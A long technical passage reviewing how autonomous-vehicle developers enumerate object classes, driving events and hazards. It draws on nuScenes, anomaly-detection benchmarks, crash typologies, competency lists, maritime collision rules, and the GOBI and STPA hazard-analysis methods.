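The labelled data used to train a detector usually contains far more examples of some classes than of others. Scale AI, which annotated nuScenes, counts 493,322 boxes around cars. The data card lists 208,240 for adults, 2,066 for children, 787 for animals and 503 for wheelchairs. Caesar and colleagues give the ratio between the least and most common classes as 1 to 10,000, which implies about 50 boxes for ambulances, the rarest class.

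The number of separate objects is smaller still. Annotators labelled each scene twice a second, so one wheelchair that stayed in view for a whole scene would have about 40 boxes. As few as 13 wheelchairs could account for all 503 boxes. A detector trained on them might learn to recognise only those wheelchairs, in those streets, and miss others.

In early results on the nuScenes benchmark, the lidar detector PointPillars achieved an average precision of 68.4 percent for cars and 59.7 percent for pedestrians, but 4.1 percent for construction vehicles and 1.1 percent for bicycles. (Average precision combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct.) Rarity was only part of the cause of the low scores, as construction vehicles also vary greatly in size and shape. In a related test that counted only objects on roads and pavements, the bicycle score rose from about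 1 to 30 percent, probably because many of the bicycles elsewhere were parked and partly hidden.

The way researchers report scores can hide poor performance on some classes. Fong and colleagues criticise the leaderboards for KITTI, an older dataset, because most papers compared only the results for cars at the medium difficulty level. The nuScenes score gives each of its ten classes equal weight, so a failure on bicycles lowers it as much as a failure on cars, but the void classes still have no effect on it.

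Researchers are now working on rare classes directly. *FOMO-3D* (2026) uses vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images, and *SemLT3D* (2026) addresses rare classes for vehicles that have only cameras. Such methods may need fewer driving examples of each class, but someone still has to decide which objects, such as wheelchairs, get their own class.

### Objects that fit several classes

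A woman pushing a bicycle fits two classes, pedestrian and bicycle. If the software assigns her only one class, that class may change from moment to moment as the viewing angle changes. In Tempe, each change erased useful information.

The difficulty also affects the labels from which detectors learn. For Panoptic nuScenes, Fong and colleagues used existing bounding boxes to label individual lidar points, and labelled the points shared by overlapping boxes as noise. They report that these points make up less than 0.8 percent of any class. The overall loss is small, but overlaps are likely when a person is holding or leaning over something, where the classes are hardest to separate.

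Merging classes can also discard information the vehicle needs. The vehicle must avoid hitting a police officer directing traffic, as it would any pedestrian, but her signals may also override the traffic light. A detector trained on the ten nuScenes benchmark classes cannot label her differently from other pedestrians. A hierarchy that places "police officer" under "pedestrian" can preserve the distinction and let the vehicle fall back on the broader class when the narrower one is uncertain. Developers can also record some properties separately, which avoids a new class for every combination. The nuScenes annotators, for example, labelled attributes such as whether a pedestrian was sitting or standing, in addition to the class.

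A system can predict how an object will move without being sure of its class. It can assign a probability to each possible class and plan for the more dangerous ones. It can also base its prediction on the object's measured motion, regardless of class, as Uber's system did after the crash. Something that has moved steadily across two lanes will probably continue into the next, whether it is a person or a bicycle.

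### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

An ADS can classify an object correctly and still respond wrongly, because the object's meaning depends on where it is. The car must stop for a stop sign at a junction, but not for a picture of one on a billboard. A fire hose coiled on a fire engine is harmless, but the car must wait if one full of water lies across the lane.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of 112 scenarios in ten categories, including look-alikes of traffic signs and signals, unusual cargo, emergency scenes, and reflections and displays. Each scenario has a normal and an anomalous response. Forty-two derive from documented incidents, and the researchers constructed the other 70 by applying the same mechanisms to new combinations of object and context.

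Each entry has six fields: the object, its usual context, an unusual context, the right response in the unusual context, the wrong response, and a one-sentence example. For the fire hose, the right response is to stop and wait until someone waves the car through, and the wrong one is to treat the hose as debris and drive over it. In another entry, a digital billboard shows a car with glowing brake lights. The right response is to keep the same speed, and the wrong one is to brake. The taxonomy therefore covers both missed hazards and unnecessary reactions. Unlike an ordinary class list, it also records the required response.

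Adejumo and colleagues used part of the taxonomy to test a monitor based on a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text. The model receives a short video clip that ends before the outcome and outputs whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares that answer with what the car did. Slowing counts as a match when the model's answer was "continue", so the monitor would not flag a car that only slowed for a billboard.

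The monitor correctly classified 83.0 percent of 235 generated video clips from 15 families of scenarios, compared with 74.5 percent for the same model when it classified each clip in one step. The monitor detected 85 of the 110 anomalous clips, compared with 59 for the one-step method, but raised false alarms on 15 of the 125 normal clips, compared with 9.

The monitor was much better at recognising unnecessary reactions than missed hazards. In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, it caught 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react. This is a serious weakness, since failures to react include driving over the hose. Half of the variant's 42 errors came from one family of scenarios involving a mural.

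These results do not show that the monitor would work in a car. All the video was artificial, and the researchers used the same 235 clips to choose the wording of an instruction to the model from more than 30 versions. The variant took a median of 46.9 seconds to process each clip, which is far too slow for driving.

In a further experiment, training the model on listed cases did not prepare it for unlisted ones. When the researchers trained it on some clips and tested it on other versions of the same scenarios, it scored 93.6 percent. When they tested it on families of scenarios absent from its training, the best score was 73.6 percent, lower than the 82.1 percent it achieved without any extra training.

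### Detecting objects that have no class

No class list is complete, so researchers have also developed ways to detect objects that are not on the list. One approach is to train a network on known classes and then look for parts of the scene that fit none of them. In the simplest version, the network gives each lidar point a probability for every known class. If even the highest probability is low, the point gets a high anomaly score. The system marks points with scores above a threshold as unknown.

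Yan and colleagues tested this approach with DriveOSS, which contains 12,661 lidar scans from 52 drives in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions. They trained the networks only on 19 known classes. The test drives also included objects the networks had never learned, such as ladders, office chairs, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. Some were there by chance, and the researchers had placed others on or beside the road.

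DriveOSS labels objects partly by location. Anything outside the 19 classes is an "outlier" if it is on or right beside the drivable surface. A bin at the kerb is therefore an outlier that the detector should find, while a bin on the far side of the pavement is an "other-object" that does not affect the score. This sensibly focuses on collision risk, but it leaves out objects that may later roll or blow into the road.

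The best overall method, LIDO, had an AUROC of 91.7 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen unknown point has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen known point about 92 percent of the time. But to catch 95 percent of the unknown points, LIDO also had to flag 32.7 percent of the known ones. At that setting, in a scan of 100,000 points with 300 on an unknown object, LIDO would flag 285 of the 300, along with more than 32,000 points on roads, buildings and cars.

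With a threshold chosen in advance on separate drives, LIDO performed about as poorly as this example suggests. Of all the points that it marked as unknown or that really were unknown, 1.07 percent were both. The false alarms also lowered its average score for recognizing the 19 known classes from 41.0 to 23.0 percent. Other methods were less consistent. One way of calculating the anomaly score reached an AUROC of 89.8 percent with one network but 50.7 percent, close to chance, with another.

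DriveOSS evaluates each scan separately. A real vehicle could compare successive scans and discard alarms that appear only once, so the benchmark may overstate how many false alarms would trigger the brakes. Yan and colleagues leave using successive scans to future work.

In open-vocabulary detection, a user supplies a list of class names as text, and the detector looks for objects that match. The list can include classes for which the detector had no labelled 3D examples in training, so a developer could add "wheelchair" or "delivery robot" without collecting thousands of examples. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) applies this method to nuScenes without additional training. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for open-vocabulary detectors that use a single camera.

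However, the user still has to think of the name. *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) points out that the standard evaluation measures how well a detector matches the supplied vocabulary, not whether it can discover objects outside that vocabulary. A high score therefore doesn't show how the system would treat an object that nobody named.

Class-free obstacle detection locates obstacles without classifying them. A common form divides the space around the vehicle into a three-dimensional grid and estimates which cells are occupied. Fong and colleagues describe two benchmarks that use automatically generated correct answers for nuScenes. Both combine successive lidar scans, trace lines of sight to separate occupied from free cells, and fill in the gaps. The benchmarks also require a class for each cell, but a vehicle can avoid an occupied cell without one. This makes the method useful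 for fallen cargo or an overturned trailer, which may not resemble anything in the training data but still take up space.

Knowing that a cell is occupied is not enough to predict what will happen next. A cardboard box on the road may stay put or blow away, and a child crouching beside it may run. Measured motion helps once an object has started to move, but the vehicle cannot use it to anticipate that a crouching child will run. In Tempe, the sensors detected an object 5.6 seconds before the impact and the system tracked it until the end, but the system did not correctly predict that the object would cross the road.

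The right response can also depend on what the object is. Koopman and Fratrik's examples of false alarms include dust clouds, falling leaves and steel plates over road works. A car whose detector reports only occupied space might stop for a dust cloud in fast traffic. If the developer tries to prevent this by making the detector ignore anything thin or low, the car may drive over a fire hose.

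## Listing the events and the required responses

An annotator can label a van from a single picture, but the picture may not show whether the van is waiting, parked or broken down. To list events, developers have to describe how objects move or stay still relative to each other and to the automated vehicle. They also have to decide what the vehicle should do in response.

### Why events are harder to list than objects

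Thorn and colleagues treat events as interactions with objects, so each object can be involved in several events. For a Level 4 system in a city, they list eleven events for vehicles alone, such as a car that brakes ahead, cuts in, parks or enters the road. The same movement can be a different event for different vehicles. When a car changes lanes, it cuts in ahead of a vehicle in the new lane and cuts out from in front of the vehicle that was following it in the old lane. The vehicle in the old lane may now face something the car had been hiding, such as a stationary lorry.

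Many events also depend on what people intend. One of the seven event factors in Koopman and Fratrik's 2019 list covers people, and it separates commands, normal behaviour, common rule-breaking, abnormal behaviour and the behaviour of people who cannot follow rules. A man crossing the road between junctions could belong to any of the last three groups, because he might be taking a usual shortcut, defying the traffic or too drunk to follow the rules. His path may look the same in each case for the first second or two, but his next movements may differ.

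Local rules and customs also affect what an ADS must handle. One of Koopman and Fratrik's examples of common rule-breaking is the parking chair, which residents of some American cities put in a parking space to reserve it. They also mention stop signs with an extra plate that lets drivers turning right keep moving. There, a car that turns right without stopping is behaving normally, and an ADS that stops may surprise the driver behind it.

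Another of the seven factors is the failure of something to move when it should. If the light turns green and the car in front stays where it is, a detector that looks for motion would find nothing, so the ADS needs an estimate of when the car should have started. It also needs a set time to wait before treating the car as an obstacle. That time must be long enough that the ADS doesn't try to overtake ordinary queues, but short enough that it doesn't sit behind a broken-down car.

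Some events do not involve traffic. Koopman and Fratrik include a passenger in distress, a supervising driver who stops paying attention, and a remote operator who oversees several vehicles and responds late.

The required response depends on the system as well as the event. Thorn and colleagues pair each event with possible responses. For a stopped vehicle ahead, their Level 4 city system may slow down, stop, change lanes or pass, while their Level 3 system for traffic jams may only slow down or stop.

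### Starting from crashes and conflicts

One way to find events is to study human drivers' crashes. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007), in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, sorted about 5.9 million American crashes from 2004 into 37 scenarios. Their figures come from a national sample of police reports and cover crashes involving at least one light vehicle, such as a car or van. Each scenario describes what the vehicles were doing and what made the crash imminent.

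Najm and colleagues counted each crash only once by checking the scenarios in a fixed order and removing each crash once it matched a scenario. They started with contributing factors such as loss of control and running a red light. A car that skids and hits the car in front therefore counts as a loss of control, even though it is also a rear-end crash. They put these factors first because a device that detects excessive speed or an imminent skid could help regardless of what the car goes on to hit.

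This rule suits a designer who wants to keep the skidding car under control, but it is less useful to the developer of the car that gets hit. For that car, the event may be an oncoming vehicle crossing the centre line. One crash can contain a different event for each vehicle, but the crash is classified under only one of them in the typology.

The most common scenario was a stopped vehicle ahead, with 975,000 crashes. Loss of control without a prior action such as turning or changing lanes came second, with 529,000. Najm and colleagues measured harm in functional years lost, which combine years of life lost with years of capacity lost to injury. Loss of control led to 478,000 lost years, or about 0.9 per crash, and stopped vehicles led to 240,000, or about 0.25 per crash. A team that ranked its tests by frequency alone would wrongly put stopped vehicles above loss of control, which did about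 twice as much harm.

The 36 named scenarios cover all but 0.6 percent of the crashes in the police reports, and the rest are classed as "other". Coverage is this high partly because the scenarios are broad. For instance, "object crash without prior vehicle maneuver" could cover a mattress, a fallen tree or a fire hose.

An older list from General Motors (GM) was more detailed. It had 44 crash types, each with a short story that often included the cause, such as a driver whose foot missed the brake pedal. In "Wave to Go", a driver stops to leave a gap and waves another driver out of a driveway, and a third driver, unaware of this, hits the car pulling out. Najm and colleagues object that repeating GM's analysis with newer data would take a lot of work, partly because the national database does not record causes like a missed pedal. Researchers can update Najm and colleagues' own typology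 every year, but it leaves out details such as the wave.

Crash records also leave out near misses. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), an American study that fitted recording equipment to vehicles in everyday use, therefore classified conflicts, which are situations with a raised risk of a crash or a noticeable interaction between road users. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 95 conflict types, although the counts in its summary table add up to 96. The types form six groups, according to whether the vehicles were, for example, travelling in the same direction, turning or crossing.

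Yildiz and colleagues, from Stanford University and the delivery-vehicle company Nuro, used the SHRP2 types to check which conflicts a collection of driving recordings contains. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one scene, so labelling their 90,000 scenes by hand would take at least 15,000 hours. They automated the work in stages:

1. An existing labelling tool marked 10,000 scenes for the presence or absence of 68 conflict types.
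2. The researchers trained a vision-language model on 8,000 of these scenes and kept 2,000 for testing. The model looked at a few key frames from each scene and answered yes or no for each type.
3. The model then labelled the other 80,000 scenes.
4. A much smaller network, SCOUT, learned to reproduce the model's labels. Its input was the data that the vehicle's perception software had already computed, which saves processing the camera images again.

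On the 2,000 test scenes, the larger vision-language model had an average F1 score of 0.84, and SCOUT had 0.80. The F1 score combines the share of conflicts found with the share of labels that are correct, and 1 is perfect. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, and the larger model took 69.4 seconds. SCOUT was weakest on turning vehicles, where it found 72 percent of the conflicts. Its average score fell to 0.70 when it was trained on 10,000 scenes instead of the full set, so the extra labels from the larger model helped considerably.

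The test labels came mostly from an automatic tool that experts had designed, although Yildiz and colleagues call them human, so the accuracy scores largely measure agreement with that tool. Two of the results for the larger model are also hard to reconcile. It labelled 76.2 percent of scenes without any error, yet only 84.5 percent of its individual labels were correct. For both to be true, about two in three labels would have to be wrong in the remaining 23.8 percent of scenes. The agreement rate may cover something other than all 68 labels.

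The published averages are for groups of conflicts, so they could hide poor results on rare types. A false label on a rare type is particularly harmful in a coverage check, because the team may conclude that its recordings contain a conflict when they do not. The test also left out single-vehicle crashes and near misses, such as running off the road, and a miscellaneous group that includes reversing.

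Yildiz and colleagues define coverage as the degree to which data contain all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain (ODD). SCOUT measures only which of 68 listed conflicts appear, and has no label for anything the SHRP2 researchers did not list. ISO's *Road vehicles — Pre-crash classification systems* (2025), a technical report that summarises national and project classifications, likewise excludes test scenarios for an ADS's operating domain.

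### Starting from required behaviour

Developers can instead list what a vehicle must be able to do. California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, drew up an early list. Thorn and colleagues reproduce a 2015 version with 18 driving tasks, marked for five settings from freeways to valet parking. The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) prints a later list of 28 "behavioral competencies" and credits it to the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The entries include merging, following a car, responding to stopped vehicles and navigating roundabouts.

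The later, longer list is more detailed in some places. The 2015 version puts work zones, temporary lane shifts and officials directing traffic into one row. The later one has a general entry for work zones and people directing traffic, plus separate entries for police and first responders, for construction workers, and for citizens directing traffic after a crash. The vehicle is to "follow" police and construction workers but only to "respond to" citizens. The different verbs suggest a difference in authority, but neither specifies what the vehicle should do.

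Splitting a broad entry into narrower ones can also leave cases out. The 2015 list has a single row for bicycles, pedestrians, animals and other moving objects. The list of 28 includes yielding to pedestrians at intersections and crosswalks, and keeping a safe distance from those at the side of the road. It has no entry for animals or for a pedestrian crossing elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe. Waymo's additions cover both, as well as school buses, railway crossings, reversing, and faults such as a blocked sensor or loss of power. The Daily Herald counted 19 additions in an article about the company's safety report.

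Waymo calls its scenario types illustrative and adjusts the set of competencies to the ODD. It tests each competency in many variations of road layout, speed and lighting. At a closed test site, its staff have jumped out of canvas bags and portable toilets beside the road, lain on skateboards, and thrown stacks of paper in front of the sensors. The published list doesn't give the number of variations for each competency or the result needed to pass.

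*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) takes a stricter definition of competency from AVSC, an American industry consortium. A competency is a capability that an ADS has demonstrated in a stated ODD context, with outcomes that testers can observe and measure. The paper distinguishes it from a maneuver, such as steering left, and from a behaviour, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. Changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h, with a target gap of two seconds and limits on harsh acceleration, would be a competency.

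By this definition, most of the 28 entries are only behaviours. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies* gives manufacturers a framework for linking competencies, which they must still choose themselves, to key scenarios in a given ODD, so that the results can support a safety case.

### Deriving behaviours from the ODD

Shinde and colleagues, who work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, start from the conditions of operation. They use a model from the German research project PEGASUS that describes a driving environment in six layers:

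- the shape of the road
- signs, signals and traffic rules
- temporary changes
- moving objects
- environmental conditions such as weather and light
- digital information

They identify the layers that matter most in each kind of place and arrive at 21 behaviours in three domains. Eight are for highway driving, including lane keeping, merging and responding to a car that cuts in. Another eight are for urban driving, including obeying traffic signals and turning left across oncoming traffic. The remaining five are for hubs, the depots and yards where vehicles queue and dock.

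Each behaviour has a template with five fields. For a lane change, the first gives the trigger, which is a route instruction or an obstacle. The second gives the entry condition, a large enough gap in the next lane, and the exit condition, that the vehicle is centred in that lane and moving smoothly. The third lists what the vehicle must detect, such as approaching cars and their turn signals. The fourth lists the measurements, including whether the vehicle kept a safe gap. The fifth describes how the requirements change with the ODD, for example a larger gap in rain or at night.

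A tester can then combine a behaviour with particular conditions. In the paper's example, the ADS must leave its lane to avoid an obstacle, on a wet highway at night, while another car cuts into the lane the ADS needs to enter. The minimum gap, measured as time to collision, rises by an illustrative 20 percent because of the rain and darkness. The paper gives no usual minimum, so the developer would have to choose and justify one. If it were 3 seconds, the minimum in these conditions would be 3.6 seconds.

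Starting from the ODD has an advantage for hubs because police reports and lists of competencies for public roads are unlikely to include tasks such as lining a truck up with a loading bay or holding its place in a yard queue. Shinde and colleagues found almost no public benchmarks for such work.

The step from layers to behaviours is less systematic than the paper claims. The urban layers include temporary changes, but none of the eight urban behaviours covers roadworks or diversions. Responding to emergency vehicles appears only in the highway domain, although these vehicles also drive through cities. The paper gives no rule for turning a layer into behaviours, so another team could produce a different list from the same six layers. It does, however, call its taxonomy illustrative and one of many possible ways to group behaviours.

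Shinde and colleagues label responding to a cut-in and avoiding people at crosswalks as mainly steering tasks. Thorn and colleagues, however, list yielding, slowing down and stopping as the responses to a pedestrian crossing the road. A team that used Shinde and colleagues' control labels to choose its tests might examine braking too little.

### A stopped lorry and a person directing traffic

Suppose a lorry has broken down on a two-way street with a solid centre line. Its driver stands in the road behind it, holds up a hand to stop the ADS, lets the oncoming cars through and then waves the ADS around the lorry. The three ways of listing events would treat this as follows.

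| Starting point | Possible entries | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and conflicts | Stopped vehicle ahead; pedestrian crash; crash with an oncoming vehicle | The hand signals |
| Required behaviour | Stopped vehicles; citizens directing traffic after a crash; people directing traffic in general | The meaning of each gesture, the driver's authority and a measure of success |
| ODD | Right of way; following distance; lane change | The person directing traffic |

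The crash typology classifies an event by what the ADS hits, so it has no entry if the ADS stops for the driver's hand signal and then passes safely. SHRP2 might record a conflict if the ADS braked late, but its types describe the vehicles' paths and would probably omit the gesture. Even GM's "Wave to Go" describes a different gesture, in which one driver waves to another at a driveway.

The list of 28 competencies at least names people who direct traffic. Its specific entry for citizens covers only the time after a crash, so a breakdown falls under the general entry. Thorn and colleagues also include hand signals, but they write "dependent on scenario configuration" instead of listing responses as they do for other events. They explain in a footnote that any of their responses might be right, which gives a tester nothing to check.

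The 21-behaviour taxonomy has no entry for people directing traffic on a public road. Its highway domain assumes that all moving objects are vehicles, which rules out the lorry driver. Its docking behaviour, however, requires a truck to detect the ground crew and their clearance signal, so the taxonomy evidently covers people directing vehicles by hand, but only in yards.

Their template would still be useful for writing the missing entry. The trigger could be a person gesturing at traffic near an obstruction, and the exit condition could be a return to the original lane with everyone at a safe distance. Whoever writes the entry would also have to decide whether the lorry driver's wave justifies crossing the solid line. If not, the ADS may wait behind the lorry until someone moves it. If so, a metric that counts violations of traffic law may record a failure, and the ADS needs some protection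 against a prankster who waves it into oncoming cars. The ADS must check the oncoming lane even when it is waved through, as "Wave to Go" illustrates.

### Failures particular to machines

Human crash records are a poor guide to situations that people handle easily. Almost every driver can recognise a woman pushing a bicycle as a person crossing the road. In Tempe, Uber's software kept changing how it classified her and discarded her tracking history each time. Najm and colleagues' typology covers the collision as a pedestrian crash, but it would not have led anyone to test what happens when the software reclassifies an object.

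A familiar type of crash can also have an unfamiliar cause. If an ADS mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard, the car behind may run into it. This crash would fall under Najm and colleagues' categories for a decelerating or stopped lead vehicle, together with hundreds of thousands of crashes in which a human driver was following too closely or not looking. GM's list had a category called "New" for crashes that might not have happened without a new safety technology. But its description refers to a human driver in control, who may have used the technology to gain mobility instead of safety, and does not mention errors by the technology itself.

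Frequencies from human driving may not apply to an ADS either. An ADS does not get drunk or fall asleep, so it might lose control less often than people do, but it might make more unnecessary stops. Thorn and colleagues used the frequency and severity of human crashes to help set testing priorities, which is a reasonable start when no record of automated driving exists. A developer with such a record should use it to revise the priorities.

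Drivers also deal with many faults before the faults cause a crash. They notice a strange noise, wipe a dirty windscreen or drive home slowly with a damaged wheel. According to Koopman and Fratrik, some safety standards count on the human driver to help handle faults, and an ADS without a driver must do that work itself. One of their examples is a sensor knocked out of alignment by a bent bracket. A camera turned by one degree will misplace an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres, enough to put a parked car partly in the wrong lane. A list that starts from human crashes would be unlikely to include this fault, because human drivers do not rely on mounted cameras to see.

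Waymo's additions to the 28 competencies include several such faults, and the Torc template could list them as triggers. But finding them requires analyzing the machine, because they don't appear in traffic records or a description of the road.

### Encounters at sea

Ships have a much shorter official list. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (1972) define three kinds of encounter between two power-driven vessels that can see each other, and specify the required response to each.

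| Encounter | How to recognise it | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | One vessel approaches from well behind the other's side, more than 22.5 degrees aft of a line straight out from it | The overtaking vessel keeps clear |
| Head-on | The vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard (right) |
| Crossing | The vessels' courses cross | The vessel with the other on its starboard side keeps clear |

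The rules for head-on and crossing vessels apply when there is a risk of collision. Other rules cover sailing and fishing vessels, ships that cannot manoeuvre properly, narrow channels and poor visibility. Harbour authorities can add their own. The core list is still short because it depends mainly on the vessels' positions and headings, so a navigator need not know the other ship's purpose or destination.

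The regulations also cover cases where a navigator is unsure which type of encounter applies. A navigator who is unsure whether a ship is overtaking must assume that it is, and one who is unsure whether an encounter is head-on must treat it as head-on. The road lists have no comparable rule for a person who might be waving at a friend or directing traffic.

The short list leaves much of the response to judgement. A vessel that must keep clear has to take "early and substantial action" and pass at a safe distance, but the regulations give no number for either. The other vessel in an overtaking or crossing encounter must at first keep its course and speed. It may act once it becomes apparent that the first vessel is not taking appropriate action, and it must act when the first vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. Here too, a failure to move as expected is an event, and the developer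 of an autonomous ship has to set the time or distance at which the ship treats that failure as apparent.

Encounters with more than two ships are harder still. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel on its port (left) side and turn away from another on its starboard side at the same time. The regulations do not rank the two duties. They require navigators to consider the special circumstances, including the limits of the vessels involved, and allow them to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. They also hold navigators responsible for neglecting any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen may require, but do not list those precautions.

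## Searching for what the first list leaves out

Koopman and Fratrik's 2019 paper has no procedure for finding the items missing from its list. Engineers in other industries have used such procedures for decades. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), common in the chemical industry, a team combines each part of a plant's design with guidewords such as "none", "more", "less", "early" and "late". For a cooling pipe, "none" means that no water flows, and "late" could mean that the water arrives after the reactor has overheated. The team then works out the causes and effects of each deviation. The guidewords help people consider deviations they might otherwise miss.

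### Guidewords for the road

*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) applies guidewords to the road and its surroundings instead of to a design. Czarnecki developed the five-step method at the University of Waterloo in Canada and calls it GOBI, for "Guideword- and Ontology-Based method for road hazard Identification".

The first step is to build an ontology of everything that could affect traffic. Czarnecki began with WISE Drive, an ontology he had published in 2018. The standard ODD taxonomies are a useful starting point, but GOBI needs far more detail. Its ontology also extends beyond the road to buildings, power lines, festivals, railways and aircraft. The detail matters because each guideword has to describe something in the ontology, so nobody will arrive at "exploding manhole" if the ontology has no manholes.

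In the second step, analysts pair each element with guidewords. The published list has 98 guidewords, including "unsecured", "misleading", "oversize" and "pranking". An ontology of 500 elements would give 49,000 pairs, most of them useless, such as "drowning lane marking". Experts discard the implausible pairs, and a language model can help them. "Unsecured" applied to a manhole gives an open shaft with no barrier around it, and "exploding" gives a manhole explosion. Vaguer guidewords help less, because the analyst still has to think of an example of an "unusual manhole".

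The third step is to analyse each hazard's causes, effects and likelihood, and the right response to it. In a manhole explosion, gas from smouldering cables, sewers or leaking pipes collects in the shaft and ignites. The blast can overturn a car, drive the cover through its floor, or throw the cover tens of metres into the air, and it may then land on other traffic. Smoke sometimes escapes through the vents for minutes beforehand, so Czarnecki wants an automated vehicle to recognise the smoke and keep its distance. The published analysis does not mention that the vehicle would then have to distinguish smoke from the harmless steam that rises from the streets of some cities. New York's fire department sent out crews for manhole explosions nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018, or about once a day.

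The fourth step is to search for public recordings of the hazard from dashcams, doorbells, drones and phones. Searchers can start with a computer-generated picture and look for real images that resemble it. They have to check that a recording is authentic, for example by comparing it with news reports. The results often include hazards nobody was looking for.

In the fifth step, annotators label the recordings and revise the lists. One dashcam video from Burlington, Ontario, shows a truck that bursts a tyre and veers into oncoming traffic. The annotation lists 11 hazardous conditions that occur in less than four seconds, including the burst tyre, the dust cloud, the loss of control and another driver's evasive manoeuvre. A collection of videos can therefore contain many more hazards than incidents. When a recording shows something new, the annotators add it to the ontology and may have to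 search earlier recordings for it.

### The catalogue and its gaps

The published catalogue has 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated with 893 videos and 344 images. Most of the recordings come from the United States and Canada. The first pass with guidewords produced only about 100 of the conditions, and the other 70 percent or so came from the recordings.

This suggests that guidewords alone miss a great deal. However, the catalogue doesn't show which entries came from which source, so it is unclear how many of the later ones are new and how many subdivide the first hundred. Some of the 11 manhole entries, such as "manhole fire", follow easily from the guidewords. It is harder to see how an analyst would think of "pedestrian emerging from manhole" without having seen it happen.

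The total of 347 also includes near-duplicates, such as "passing on shoulder" and "overtaking on shoulder", or "dump truck with raised bucket" and "dump truck driving with raised bucket". Czarnecki considers the exact form of the taxonomy less important than covering all reasonably foreseeable hazards. That is sensible for a designer, but it makes the total a poor measure of how much the catalogue covers.

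The catalogue also omits some ordinary hazards. It has entries for a skydiver, a paraglider and a balloon landing on the road, but none for a parked car's door opening in front of a cyclist. Combining "car door" with "sudden" or "unaware" could have led an analyst to this hazard, so either the ontology did not contain car doors or nobody kept the combination.

Czarnecki acknowledges that the catalogue is incomplete and needs continued work. He also points out that most of its hazards come from human driving. "Pedestrian pranking autonomous vehicle" is one of the few that concern automation directly. A single camera may miss part of what happened, such as what made a driver swerve.

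### Searching the vehicle's own commands

GOBI covers only hazards outside the vehicle. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from what a system's controllers do. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues explain in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed.

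Analysts using STPA first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers and the commands each one gives. For every command, they look for circumstances that would make it unsafe and write a constraint to prevent each "unsafe control action" they find. Unsafe control actions fall into four types, shown here for an ADS that controls the brakes.

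| Type of unsafe control action | Example for braking |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The ADS does not brake for a person crossing |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The ADS brakes hard on a clear motorway |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ADS brakes one second after recognising the danger |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The ADS releases the brakes while the person is still in front of the car |

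The third row describes what happened in Tempe, where Uber's software held back braking for one second. An analyst who worked through the table would have had to consider such a delay, regardless of who was crossing the road. A list of external hazards would not have included it. However, STPA would not lead an analyst to consider exploding manholes. Czarnecki therefore suggests using GOBI first and then STPA to examine how the vehicle might respond to each hazard.

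STPA can be thorough only about what is in the diagram. The software that Tetteh and colleagues built creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. A language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. With four types, three controllers with five commands each would produce 60 entries. But the model also supplies the list of controllers. If it omits the remote operator, the software creates no entry for an operator who responds too late.

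The length of the list also depends on who does the analysis. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Such lists are hard to compare because two analyses may describe the same item in different words. An early version of the comparison software compared labels and reported total disagreement whenever the models gave the same controller different names. The researchers then matched items by shared words, and a second check based on meaning matched another 43 to 61 percent of the items in most categories.

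### Sorting corner cases by level

Perception researchers often use the term "corner cases" for rare or unexpected situations that a system may handle badly. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into five levels, from faulty pixels to unusual sequences of events. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces a later version by Heidecker and colleagues that divides the lowest level in two and adds lidar and radar.

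| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The sensor is defective | Dead pixels in a camera |
| Physical | The sensor works but cannot measure properly | Black cars disappear from lidar data |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole look different | A car from continental Europe arrives in Britain |
| Object | An object is unfamiliar | A bear stands in a residential street |
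| Scene | Familiar objects appear in an unusual place or number | A fallen tree lies in the road |
| Scenario | Events unfold in an unusual or risky way | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The levels run roughly from easiest to hardest to detect, but this order is a poor guide to danger. One scenario-level example, a railway crossing with open gates, is harmless but new to the system. Dead pixels are at the lowest level, even though they could hide a pedestrian.

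The levels are more useful for sorting cases than for finding them. A team that has thought only about strange objects can use them to see that it should also consider sensor faults. Breitenstein and colleagues wrote several examples for each level, meant almost as instructions for people recording test data. But the term "object level" does not help anyone think of a bear the way the word "exploding" helps them think of an exploding manhole.

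Bogdoll and colleagues built an ontology that can describe corner cases from every level and convert them into scenarios for a simulator. It has 100 classes, including one for miscellaneous objects, to which a designer can attach any 3D model. Designers can therefore represent almost anything they think of, but they must still come up with the corner cases themselves.

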